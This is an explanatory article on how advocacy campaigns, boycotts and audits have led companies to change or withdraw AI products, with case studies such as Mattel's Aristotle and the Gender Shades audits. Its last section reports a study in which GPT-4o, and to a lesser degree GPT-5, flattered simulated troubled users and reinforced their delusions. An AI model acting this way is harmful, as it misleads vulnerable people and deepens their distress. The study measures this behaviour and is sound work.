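# How much civil society campaigns have changed AI products

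## How to tell whether a campaign changed a product

Civil society campaigns over AI are organised public efforts by advocacy groups, charities, unions, professional bodies and citizens' coalitions to make a named company or agency withdraw or change an AI system. These campaigns have grown more visible since about 2017, as software that recognises faces, follows speech or scores people moved into homes, offices and police stations. They have targeted face recognition for police, talking toys, chatbots, military contracts and, more recently, how companies test and release the most capable general-purpose models.

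The British government dropped an algorithm for setting school-leavers' exam grades in 2020 after students protested, and Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after its employees protested. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes, credits the protesters in both cases. It is usually easy to establish that a product changed. The harder part is attribution, which means judging how far a company moved because of the campaign and how far because of other causes, such as a lawsuit, a new law, rising costs or weak sales.

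### Who campaigns, and what they can win

The challengers in Pi and colleagues' cases are individuals whom a system has harmed, public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and sometimes regulators who support the others. An individual's complaint becomes part of a campaign when organisers attach a public demand to it. When many people complain without organisers, the result is a backlash with no agreed demand, so nobody can check afterwards whether the company did what was asked.

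Campaigners use a fairly small set of tools. A petition gathers signatures behind a single demand. An open letter relies more on who signs it than on how many people do. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child advocacy groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay asking them to suspend sales of toys with built-in chatbots and to reply by Christmas, according to *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (2026) by Fairplay, an American children's charity and member of the coalition. In a boycott, customers or partners refuse to deal with a company until it changes course. In a staff protest, employees sign letters or refuse work.

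In an audit, outsiders test a product and publish the results. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) traced 40 attempts to end the use of particular algorithms and found large audits highly effective. One of these audits, Gender Shades, tested commercial face recognition for racial and gender differences in accuracy. Many organisations cited it when they later suspended sales or use of the technology. Other campaigners complain to a regulator. EPIC (2017), an American privacy group, says that in 2016 it and several consumer groups told the Federal Trade Commission that an internet-connected doll named Cayla spied on children.

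A concession is any change the target makes in the direction of the demand. The lowest outcome is no concession, as when Jordan's government kept using Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash assistance, despite calls to drop it. Delay ranks next and is hard to interpret, because a company may postpone a launch as a step towards cancelling it or may be waiting for the campaigners to give up. Pi and colleagues count delay among the tactics institutions use to resist.

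A repair changes the product but keeps it in use. When independent investigators exposed flaws in a sepsis prediction tool used by several hundred American hospitals, its maker, Epic, rebuilt it and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. A withdrawal ends the product or feature, which Johnson and colleagues call abandonment. The largest concession is a withdrawal that leads competitors to drop similar products, even though the campaign named only one company.

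### Why credit is hard to assign

The ideal test would compare what a company did with what it would have done without the campaign. Nobody can observe the second, and the substitutes are poor because campaigns and rival causes tend to arrive together. The fault that prompts a petition also draws reporters, regulators and lawyers, and puts off buyers. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, restricted minors' use of its chats after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, while public-interest groups were also coordinating lawsuits against it. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each of these contributed. Pi and colleagues add that an institution's own calculations can matter as much as public pressure, or more. These include what it would lose by giving in, what it would lose by carrying on, and whether a substitute is available.

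Companies could settle many of these disputes by explaining their decisions, but they seldom do. No court or law required most of the withdrawals that Johnson and colleagues studied, yet relatively few owners published a reason. Those who did often named the harm the algorithm caused. Johnson and colleagues suspect that other motives, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections, went unmentioned. Published reasons can understate or overstate a campaign's influence. A company that admits it yielded invites more petitions, so it may give another reason, while a company with a failing product may cite ethics instead of poor sales to look better.

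Campaigners depend on members and donors who want results, so they announce victories quickly and rarely announce defeats. Research then underrepresents failed campaigns too. Pi and colleagues found many of their candidate cases by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "petition", and Johnson and colleagues favoured cases with enough public documents to build a timeline. Both choices are sensible, but they miss petitions that no reporter noticed. Only a small share of recorded AI incidents end in withdrawal, and the share is presumably even smaller among unrecorded ones.

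Even when a campaign succeeds, the public may not be able to see the result. One user's complaint that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin went viral, and Zoom invited him to a private call. He left the call thinking the company took the problem seriously, but outsiders could not tell what it had promised.

### Four questions and three grades

Four questions bring some order to a disputed case:

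1. Did the change match the demand, and did it follow closely?
2. What reason did the company give, in public or in internal documents?
3. What rival causes were present?
4. Does the change still hold today?

A match between what campaigners demanded and what the company did is better evidence of influence than timing. If campaigners demand that a company cancel a product and it does, the campaign is at least a possible cause. A quick response strengthens the case only if the company could plausibly have made the decision in that time. A large firm that cancels a product the morning after a protest had probably been discussing it for some time, and earlier protests may or may not have been the reason.

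Internal documents are better evidence than public statements, since executives write them for colleagues and not for the press. The test for a rival cause is whether it would have been enough to change the product on its own. Sometimes a rival cause is the campaign's own work, such as a lawsuit that the campaigners brought or a law they lobbied for. The campaign then gets the credit, provided someone can document the link.

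Attribution to a campaign is strong when the change matches the demand and follows it closely, the company names the campaign or its complaint in its statements or documents, and no other cause would have been enough alone. It is partial when the match and timing are right but the company gives no reason or a different one, or when there is another plausible cause. It is weak when the change does not match the demand, when the company had decided on it before the pressure began, or when the evidence shows that something else, such as a court order, caused it.

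How long a change lasts shows how much the campaign achieved, but does not affect the grade. A 2017 settlement required Idaho to replace a formula that had cut disabled residents' home-care budgets, but Pi and colleagues report that the state had still not finished by 2026. A withdrawn system may also return under another name, from another seller or in another place, which Johnson and colleagues call reincarnation. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a system for predicting crime, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property, and it has kept versions of the software going.

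### Mattel's Aristotle

The toymaker Mattel showed a smart hub named Aristotle at a Las Vegas trade fair in January 2017. *Mattel Cancels Baby-Monitoring Smart Hub Amid Privacy Concerns* (Vanian, 2017) describes its camera, microphone, speaker and light, and says it could dim the lights when it heard a child cry and recognise when nappies were running low. Mattel meant it to stay in the child's room for years and eventually help with homework.

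On 9 May the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, now Fairplay, called on Mattel to stop production of Aristotle and announced a petition in *Experts and Advocates Ask Mattel to Stop AI “Aristotle” From Spying* (2017). The Story of Stuff Project, another nonprofit, also ran a petition. On 2 October the two groups' directors, Golin and O'Heaney (2017), sent Mattel's chief executive a letter with more than 15,000 signatures, 62 of them from specialists in child development, education and privacy. Two days later Mattel announced that it would not sell Aristotle.

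Mattel did what the petition asked and did not release Aristotle, but the two-day gap proves little about whether the campaign caused that decision. Golin and O'Heaney acknowledged in their own letter that Mattel had "again delayed the launch" and had no plans to sell Aristotle in 2017, and they allowed that there might be "another reason for the delay". Mattel was therefore already backing away when the signatures arrived. But the petitions had been public since May and may have contributed to that retreat.

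Mattel attributed its decision to scrap Aristotle to its technology strategy, not to the campaign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mattel scraps Aristotle, a kid-focused AI device* (2017), the company said that Sven Gerjets, a chief technology officer who had joined in July, reviewed the product and that it did not "fully align with Mattel's new technology strategy". Mattel described the decision as internal. The quoted passages do not mention privacy, child development or the petition. Vanian asked the company for more information, but his article includes no reply.

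Taken at face value, Mattel's stated reason neither supports nor refutes the campaigners' account. "Technology strategy" is a broad phrase, and it would be odd for a review of a microphone and camera for infants' bedrooms to leave out the public objections. The petition had been running for about two months when Gerjets arrived, so he could have considered it from the start, but Mattel's statement doesn't show whether he did.

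Mattel had substantial reasons besides the campaign to cancel Aristotle. Its chief executive, Margaret Georgiadis, had come from Google shortly after Mattel announced the device, and Vanian places the cancellation within a wider overhaul of the company's technology under her. Both she and Gerjets had inherited Aristotle, and new managers often drop their predecessors' projects. Mattel's talking doll Hello Barbie had also recently sold poorly at launch after bad reviews. But many of the reviewers complained about privacy, which was also one of the petitioners' main objections, so the doll's poor sales are not clearly a separate explanation.

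Pressure from Congress may also have influenced Mattel's decision. On the Friday before the cancellation, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Joe Barton wrote to Mattel asking how the device would collect, store and protect children's data. They did not ask Mattel to cancel it, and Barton said the aim was "not to stifle innovation and product development", according to Next TV's *Markey, Barton Press Mattel on Baby Monitor Privacy*. The cancellation therefore fits the petitioners' demand better than the lawmakers'. But Markey had co-written the federal law on children's online privacy, and dropping the product was one way for Mattel to make his questions moot. If the petition prompted the lawmakers' letter, the campaign was also partly responsible for that pressure, but public accounts do not establish that it did.

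The campaigners were confident that they had made Mattel cancel Aristotle. The Boston group's press release, *Advocates Commend Mattel For Scrapping “Aristotle” AI Device For Babies & Children* (2017), presented the cancellation as a response to the campaign. It put the signatures at more than 20,000, compared with 15,000 in the letter three days earlier, while The Story of Stuff Project gave almost 18,000. EPIC wrote that the campaign "led Mattel to cancel", and the ACLU of Massachusetts, in *No, constant monitoring and tracking of everything we do is not inevitable*, concluded that people who fight back win. Neither was an independent witness, since EPIC's president and an ACLU of Massachusetts programme director were among the 62 specialists who had signed the petition. The Office of Senator Markey was more careful in *Lawmakers express concerns about impact of the device on children’s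 development*, writing only that Mattel "subsequently canceled the product".

Attribution to the campaign is partial in the Aristotle case, and closer to weak than strong. The campaign asked Mattel to end the product and was under way before the review that ended it, but Mattel gave another reason, and the change of management might have been enough on its own. A memo from Gerjets's review that cited the petition would strengthen the attribution, and one showing that Mattel had lost faith in the device before May would weaken it.

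Aristotle has stayed cancelled, but the withdrawal did not spread to other products. The year after the cancellation, Markey and Barton wrote to Amazon about a version of its Echo speaker for children. In June 2025 Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It planned to announce a first product that year but postponed the release in December.

Mattel's delay of its first toy with OpenAI renewed the argument over who deserved credit. In its *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025), Fairplay thanked Mattel for having "heard the concerns" of its coalition. According to Futurism, Mattel said its first products would be for families and older customers. MediaPost thought Mattel probably chose that focus because OpenAI requires users of its developer interface to be at least 13.

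## What boycotts and protests have won from other companies

A single case such as Aristotle cannot show how often campaigns work. Since the 1980s, researchers have used newspaper reports of boycotts and protests against companies of all kinds to calculate what share of campaigns win concessions and to explain why some companies give way and others hold out. Nearly all of this work predates AI products, but it gives a reasonable starting estimate of a campaign's chances against an AI company.

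### Why some companies give way

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, proposed the best-known explanation of how companies respond to boycotts in his 2008 paper *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*. He took a model that sociologists had developed to explain how protest movements influence governments and applied it to boycotts of American corporations. The sociologists argued that a movement seldom changes policy by its own strength, and that its effect depends on the circumstances of the politicians it confronts.

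Campaigners have no say inside the company, where a few managers make the decisions, so they call a boycott to threaten its sales and reputation. Most customers and investors learn of the boycott only if reporters cover it, so the threat reaches the company largely through the press. King expected companies that had recently lost sales or reputation to concede more readily, because further losses would hurt them most.

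King studied boycotts that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. Contrary to prediction, earlier sales declines made no significant difference, according to a Kellogg School of Management summary that appears in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. King concluded that a boycott works mainly by damaging a company's reputation and may not need to reduce sales.

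The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, led a boycott of Heinz over the dolphins killed in fishing for its StarKist tuna. According to *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), the group's director did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce revenue. He wanted the public to see Heinz as a slaughterer of dolphins, because the company was presenting itself as caring and health-conscious.

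Reporters choose which boycotts to cover and probably give more space to serious grievances, which weakens the evidence that coverage leads companies to concede. A company may concede because its conduct was hard to defend, rather than because of the coverage. Researchers can control for a company's size or the type of issue, but they have no good measure of how badly the company behaved.

King found in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) that boycotts got more media coverage when a formal organisation ran them, when they included public demonstrations and when celebrities endorsed them. According to the Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), companies near the top of *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies drew 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, and King advised them to concede early.

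That advice seems to conflict with his earlier finding that companies with strong reputations tend to resist. Perhaps an admired company has little reason to give in while a campaign gets little coverage, but much to lose once coverage grows. If so, campaigners have more leverage over a household name than over a little-known specialist supplier.

### How often boycotts win

About a quarter of the boycotts that reached the American national press won a concession. King estimates "at least a quarter" from his own work and that of Monroe Friedman, an earlier boycott researcher. The share was slightly lower in a later study, for which King and two co-authors picked 300 large companies at random and searched the press for boycotts of them between 1993 and 2009. They found 210, and about 22% ended with the company conceding, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

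The summary that NewsOne quotes gives a higher figure for King's 2008 sample, with 53 of 144 companies (37%) conceding. The two figures may have different denominators, since researchers often drop companies with incomplete financial records, and 53 concessions would be a quarter of about 210 targets. The lower figure is safer to use because the separate later sample came close to it.

The counts record only whether a company conceded, so they treat a small concession the same as a large one. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition, a civil rights group, boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota pulled the advertisement and said it would raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%. Pulling an advertisement costs less than cancelling a product after years of development. Religious complaints were the most common type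 in King's 2011 data, at 23%, while consumer product problems made up only 9%.

Like the collections of AI disputes, these samples miss campaigns that the press did not report, so the base rate is probably too high for campaigns in general. McDonnell and King think that probably none of the companies missing from their sample responded to the boycotts against them. If one unreported boycott failed for every reported one, the success rate would fall from 25% to 12.5%. King argues that a boycott nobody notices is unlikely to disrupt a company, so a study of disruption can leave it out. That is fair for his purpose, but an organiser deciding whether to start a campaign cannot know in advance whether the press will report it.

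The counts could also be wrong in the other direction, because some companies concede privately to avoid a boycott and newspaper searches miss those concessions. The counts also include an unknown number of companies that would have changed anyway. A quarter is therefore the share of companies that conceded, and the share that conceded because of a boycott must be lower.

### What happens to share prices and sales

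Another way to measure the pressure is to look at investors. King and a co-author studied 342 protests against listed companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. For each company they estimated how its shares usually moved with the market, using the 239 days before the period under study, and then calculated the part of each day's movement that the estimate did not explain:

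abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how closely it follows the market. The abnormal returns from twenty days before each protest to five days after it added up to an average fall of about 1%. Excluding protests that coincided with other company news, such as an earnings announcement, reduced the fall to 0.4%.

Shares fell by 0.1% for every paragraph the newspaper printed about a protest, according to BYU, where King then taught. The median article had eight paragraphs, which implies a fall of 0.8%. The estimate was only just statistically significant, so its exact size is uncertain. The number of protesters had no detectable effect on the share price, and larger protests did not get noticeably longer articles. Shares fell more after protests over labour or consumer issues than after protests over other matters.

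King's 2011 study applied the same method to boycotts. Shares in the targeted companies fell by an average of half a percent when campaigners announced a boycott, and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. But Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers* cites a 1997 study in which target companies' value rose by an average of 0.76% on the day the news broke, and a 2012 study which found that investors tended not to react badly to boycotts that began online between 2004 and 2008. Managers would find it hard to distinguish even a real fall of half a percent from an ordinary day's trading.

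The evidence on sales is also mixed. Institutional Investor describes a study by the economists Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie of the 2003 American boycott of French wine over France's opposition to the Iraq war. Sales fell by 26% at the boycott's peak and by 13% on average over six months. The boycott was closer to a backlash than a campaign, since winemakers could not change French foreign policy.

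In 2020, after the chief executive of Goya, a Latin American food brand, endorsed Donald Trump, opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy more. SciTechDaily reported that the extra buying briefly but significantly raised Goya's sales, and that the boycott had a temporary effect in heavily Democratic counties.

King says in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. He explains that people are slow to change their shopping habits and that many boycotters were never customers, as with animal rights activists boycotting KFC.

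### Publicity in place of concessions

A company under pressure can also try to improve its image without giving campaigners what they asked for. McDonnell and King tested this on 221 cases between 1990 and 2005 in which a boycott targeted a listed company. They counted the press releases in which each company publicised its good works, such as donations, disaster relief and environmental programmes. The average rose from 2.42 in the six months before the boycott to 3.37 in the six months after. They also matched each company with one that had not been boycotted but had a similar size, reputation and record of such releases, and these companies showed no comparable rise.

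Companies issued about 12% more of these releases for each additional newspaper article about the boycott. None of the releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King also compared the content of the releases before and after the boycott, and found that companies were no more likely to give money and did not give larger sums.

Burger King responded similarly in 1990, when a Christian group boycotted it for sponsoring television programmes the group considered offensive. After two months, the company paid for newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". In the same way, an AI company could answer a demand to withdraw a children's chatbot by donating to a digital literacy charity.

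Symbolic responses can still matter later. In the sample of 300 companies, those that activists targeted most often were the most likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or start publishing a report on it. King argues that these steps make a company more receptive to the next demand by bringing in people who share some of the activists' aims. His example is Nike, which for years denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After campus protests in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct and began auditing the factories, and in 2001 it created a corporate responsibility committee.

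The share of companies with such a committee rose from about 13% to 28% between 1993 and 2009. But committees and reports were becoming normal at large companies in those years, so activists can take credit for only part of the increase.

### Whether the figures still hold

The concession rates come from boycotts that began in 2009 or earlier, long before the first boycotts of AI products, such as the one against ChatGPT in 2026. Boycotts have since become much more common. *The Boycott That Sunk Bill O'Reilly Has a Dangerous Downside* (Werner, 2017) notes that the six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007. A single campaign against companies with ties to Trump called for more than 50 in a little over 200 days. Werner, who studies business and politics at the University of Texas, thinks each new boycott makes the others less likely to succeed. King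 raised the same possibility in 2017 and suggested that companies might now do better to wait for the public to move on.

More recent research has not updated the concession rate. The Goya study measured sales, and Jasper and King's *Strategic Interactions in Consumer Politics* (2024) offers a framework without counting concessions. It concludes that organised groups tend to affect a boycott's outcome more than individual shoppers' choices do. If companies concede because of press coverage, and more boycotts now compete for it, the rate today is probably below a quarter, but nobody has measured it.

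### Whether companies keep their promises

The boycott counts record companies' agreements but not whether the companies kept them. In campaigns against cages for egg-laying hens, the organisers did keep checking. They asked food companies for a narrow pledge to buy only cage-free eggs by a stated year.

These groups target one company at a time. A group first asks the company privately for the pledge. If the company refuses, the group campaigns against it publicly and escalates in stages, for example from petitions and social media posts to protests outside its premises. When the company signs, the group ends the campaign and moves on to a competitor, citing the pledge as evidence that the change is affordable.

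The approach fits King's model because it concentrates bad publicity on one company's reputation and gives managers a sure way to end it. Some AI safety groups have since borrowed the method. The Open Wing Alliance, which The Humane League founded, also benefits from scale. Its 84 member organisations in 72 countries can make the same demand of a multinational in many markets at once.

Each year the alliance ranks companies in five sectors by their progress on their pledges and publishes the names of those that lag, according to The Humane League. Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge* reports that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024 or earlier, up from 89% the previous year. A press release that BriefGlance carried in May 2026, *Cage-Free Divide*, still gives 92%.

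The 92% fulfillment rate is impressive for voluntary promises, but it applies to only some of them. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* covers 1,147 companies, while the Open Wing Alliance (2023) had counted almost 2,500 pledges worldwide two years earlier. Many of the other pledges presumably had later deadlines.

The figure also gives a small café chain the same weight as a supermarket. When Betts announced the result on an online forum, a reader asked whether the alliance had considered weighting companies by the number of hens or eggs involved. If the biggest buyers were the slowest, 92% would overstate the benefit to hens.

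Campaigners can also count a pledge as fulfilled when a company has used credits to meet it. In February 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 shops in over 50 countries, for reaching 100% cage-free eggs. The company was the first to report using egg credits, which let a buyer pay for cage-free production elsewhere when it cannot get the eggs locally. The eggs in a particular shop may therefore still come from caged hens.

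The share of American laying hens in cage-free housing, a better measure of what changed on farms, rose from 10% to 48% in the decade to May 2026. But 11 states have passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens, and Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that laws like these and the European Union's ban on battery cages from 2012 could explain some of the increase in pledges. Animal charities campaigned for some of the state laws, including California's, so the laws are not entirely separate from the campaigns.

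Only part of the change can be attributed to the company campaigns. The pledges match what campaigners asked for, and many companies kept them, but a company that sells eggs in California would have had to change its supply there anyway.

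## Experiments and before-and-after tests

Two studies of AI, from 2019 and 2020, come closer to isolating the effect of pressure than the boycott counts do, because each compared people or companies that faced pressure with others that did not. One was an experiment on managers, and the other retested face-analysis software after an audit had named some of the companies selling it. Both predate ChatGPT. Researchers and journalists have since retested chatbots and image generators after critical reports, but mostly without a comparison group.

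### How managers respond to arguments about bias

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, ran two online studies in January 2020, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants played a manager deciding whether to adopt an algorithm, once for hiring at a technology company and once for lending. At the end of each case, they learned that the algorithm's results were uneven, by gender in one study and by race in the other. They then recommended for or against adoption and estimated how likely lawsuits or bad press would be.

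In the gender study, a third of the participants read a *Fortune* op-ed between the two cases arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. Another third read a *Harvard Business Review* piece arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace. The rest read nothing. Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, lawsuits, laws and market trends can't explain the differences between them.

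Cowgill and colleagues report those differences in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers around their average, and using it allows comparison between questions with different scales. The *Fortune* op-ed lowered recommendations to adopt by 0.28 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, this modest shift puts the average *Fortune* reader at about the 39th percentile of the people who had read nothing. The shift was clearest when participants answered on a graded scale instead of choosing yes or no. The *Harvard Business Review* piece raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations, which puts its average reader at about the 58th percentile.

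Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity seems to explain much of the effect. *Fortune* readers rated such trouble 0.19 standard deviations more likely, while readers of the other piece rated it 0.12 less likely. This fits King's finding that boycotts work mainly through reputation. But the experiment did not vary fear separately from the rest of the argument. *Fortune* readers also had a more negative view of the technology's overall impact, so some may have rejected the algorithm because they thought it was wrong.

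Managers who rejected the algorithm were not necessarily reducing bias, because in both cases the existing human process was more uneven than the software. Some participants saw the figures comparing the two, some could click to see them, and others were not told about them. *Fortune* readers who had the option to look gave the figures less weight. The op-ed still discouraged adoption when the algorithm would have narrowed the gap, and when participants imagined that engineers had spent six months improving it. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that, because human judgements are harder to audit, going back to human review may protect a company from lawsuits without making its decisions fairer.

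Campaigners who tell managers that bias is unavoidable make them more likely to withdraw the software, even where repairing it would do more good. Comparing the software with human decisions encourages managers to keep a system that improves on those decisions, but gives them less reason to drop a system altogether.

The race study tested whether a scientific appearance makes criticism more persuasive. Participants read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. In one version, the expert was a physicist who repeated the report's points in mathematical notation. In the other, a sociologist made the same points in plain text. The scientific version lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical and raised them by 0.27 when it was favourable. An audit full of figures may be persuasive partly for this reason, and so may the company's rebuttal.

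All these choices were hypothetical, with no one's budget or career at stake, and participants made them minutes after reading. Only about half of the people in the gender study, and fewer in the other, said they had or might have a job that involves such decisions. Participants were considering a new system, which is easier to refuse than one a company has already paid for. Reading an op-ed also differs from facing a campaign that makes demands of a particular company and gathers more signatures over time. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

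Few newer experiments address this question. *AI-washing* (2025) tested how consumers react when they learn that a company has exaggerated or understated its use of AI, so it is closer to research on misleading advertising than to research on campaigns.

### The companies that Gender Shades named

The Gender Shades audit tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru assembled portraits of parliamentarians, balanced by sex and skin tone. Other common test sets contained as few as 5.4% darker-skinned faces, so a product could score well on them while misclassifying many of those faces. In May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. All three did worst on darker-skinned women.

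Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017, without saying who else they had tested, and named all three publicly in February 2018. Because they named several rivals at once, any company that failed to improve would look worse beside the others.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos, a small company in Miami. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. Neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

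FedScoop's *Study finds biases in Amazon Rekognition's facial analysis tool* calls Amazon and Kairos "a kind of control group". In a full comparison, the calculation would be:

effect of naming = change at named companies − change at unnamed companies

Raji and Buolamwini could measure only the change at the named companies. Nobody had run these portraits through Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so those companies' error rates might also have been falling. Face-analysis software was improving quickly in those years, and some of the progress at IBM, Microsoft and Face++ would probably have happened without the audit.

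A rough calculation suggests that the whole industry is unlikely to have improved as much as the named companies did, though a smaller improvement is quite possible. Among the named companies, the smallest fall in the error rate on darker-skinned women was 17.7 points. For Amazon's rate to have fallen that much, it would have had to start at about 49%, roughly what random guessing between the two possible answers would produce. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%.

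The unnamed companies were also an imperfect match for the named ones. Their overall error rates in August 2018, 8.66% at Amazon and 6.60% at Kairos, were already lower than those of IBM (12.1%) and Face++ (9.9%) had been before the audit. They may have started with better products or improved in the meantime. Kairos had also responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon faced criticism for promoting face recognition to police. Both were therefore under some pressure, which would make the effect of naming look smaller than it was.

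It is also unclear whether the audit prompted IBM's improvements. IBM's new version was ready when the audit became public, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own. IBM may have done this work because it was warned privately two months earlier, or it may already have been improving the product.

IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and ordinary development alone was unlikely to produce an improvement of that size. Attribution to the audit is therefore strong for Microsoft, slightly weaker for IBM because of the timing, and partial for Face++, which said little in English about its reasons. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) is among the later accounts that state the causal link without qualification, saying that the audit "pressured companies to act".

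After the follow-up named Amazon, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, a company whose software no published audit had covered. The test, run in October 2019, used photographs of 80 celebrities. The table gives the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served groups when the software guessed a person's sex.

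| Company | First named | May 2017 | August 2018 | October 2019 (celebrity photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2018 | 34.4 | 16.7 | no test |
| Face++ | 2018 | 33.7 | 3.6 | no test |
| Microsoft | 2018 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Amazon | 2019 | no test | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Kairos | 2019 | no test | 22.5 | no test |
| Clarifai | not before this test | no test | no test | 19.1 |

Amazon's gap almost disappeared after the researchers named the company, just as Microsoft's had a year earlier. Celebrity photographs may be easier to classify than parliamentary portraits, but Clarifai's gap of 19.1 points shows that they were not easy for every system. The similar drops at Amazon and Microsoft are the best evidence that naming a company speeds up a fix, but they do not show how much of Amazon's improvement came from the publicity. Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, told FedScoop that the researchers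 had tested an outdated version and that the company had since improved it.

### Repairs that stop where the test stops

Microsoft and Amazon had improved on the task that outsiders had tested. When Raji and colleagues had the same products guess people's ages, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups was 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon, and both were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. Clarifai's gap was only 11.21 points, but its software guessed ages poorly for every group. Raji and colleagues infer that audits may push companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors test publicly.

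Researchers at the University of Washington found in 2015 that women made up 11% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO", when 27% of American chief executives were women. Google later said it had fixed the problem. In 2022, another team at the university found that results for "CEO" did match the real proportion, but adding "United States" to the search produced fewer women. Searches for other occupations changed in the same way, as did results on Baidu, Naver and Yandex. Chirag Shah, the senior researcher, called fixing one search term at a time "whack-a-mole".

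Companies also choose how to measure their own fixes. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women after its update, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Amazon also cited an internal test with a 99% threshold, but that test measured a different task, matching faces to identities. Campaigners who accept a company's own figures may therefore conclude too early that a problem is fixed.

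A perfect score would not have settled whether companies should sell the product. Buolamwini wrote to Amazon in 2018 that flawless software would not reduce the potential for police to abuse it against marginalised groups. Raji and colleagues write that software that sorts faces into male and female can harm transgender and non-binary people whether or not its guesses are right. They also warn against treating an accuracy audit as a safety certificate, as some proposed American laws would have done.

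IBM's effort to make its software more accurate on varied faces raised a problem of consent. The company assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but as Raji and colleagues point out, neither the people who posted the photographs nor those pictured had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset. The audit had put pressure on companies to improve accuracy, and collecting more faces was one way to do that. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon did not stop or pause sales of face recognition to police until 2020, and by then they were under other pressures too.

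### Retests of chatbots and image generators

Retesting a chatbot is harder than retesting face-analysis software, because its maker may alter or replace the underlying model at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeatedly tested language models over 13 months by asking whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The models gave more money to founders from elite universities in every run. The providers retired two of the four original models within a year and withdrew a third from the route Facchini used to access it. The fourth kept its name, but its bias shrank by about a fifth.

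Facchini describes no campaign against that model. If an advocacy group had published the first result and demanded a fix, it could have claimed the smaller bias a year later as a success. A before-and-after test of a chatbot therefore needs either an uncriticised product for comparison or several measurements from before the criticism, to show how much the results change without criticism.

The strongest recent retest concerns chatbots that encourage delusions. In mid-2025 newspapers described users whose long conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into conspiracy theories or breakdowns. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, the model in many of those stories, with its successor, GPT-5. Another AI model played a troubled user in 20-turn conversations, and two research assistants graded each reply for behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing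 delusions. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still often flattered the user and rarely challenged what they said.

The improvement is large and matches the complaints, but at most part of it can be attributed to press criticism. OpenAI had several reasons to make it, including lawsuits, and a new model brings many changes at once. The sample was also small, with 14 opening prompts for each version. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model two months apart through the developer interface, its behaviour reversed completely.

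The BBC's research on news answers came closer to a planned before-and-after test. In February 2025 it published a critical report on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, based on answers from December 2024. It repeated the exercise in May and June with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares 362 BBC-rated answers from the first round with 237 from the second. The share with at least one significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to attribute to chance.

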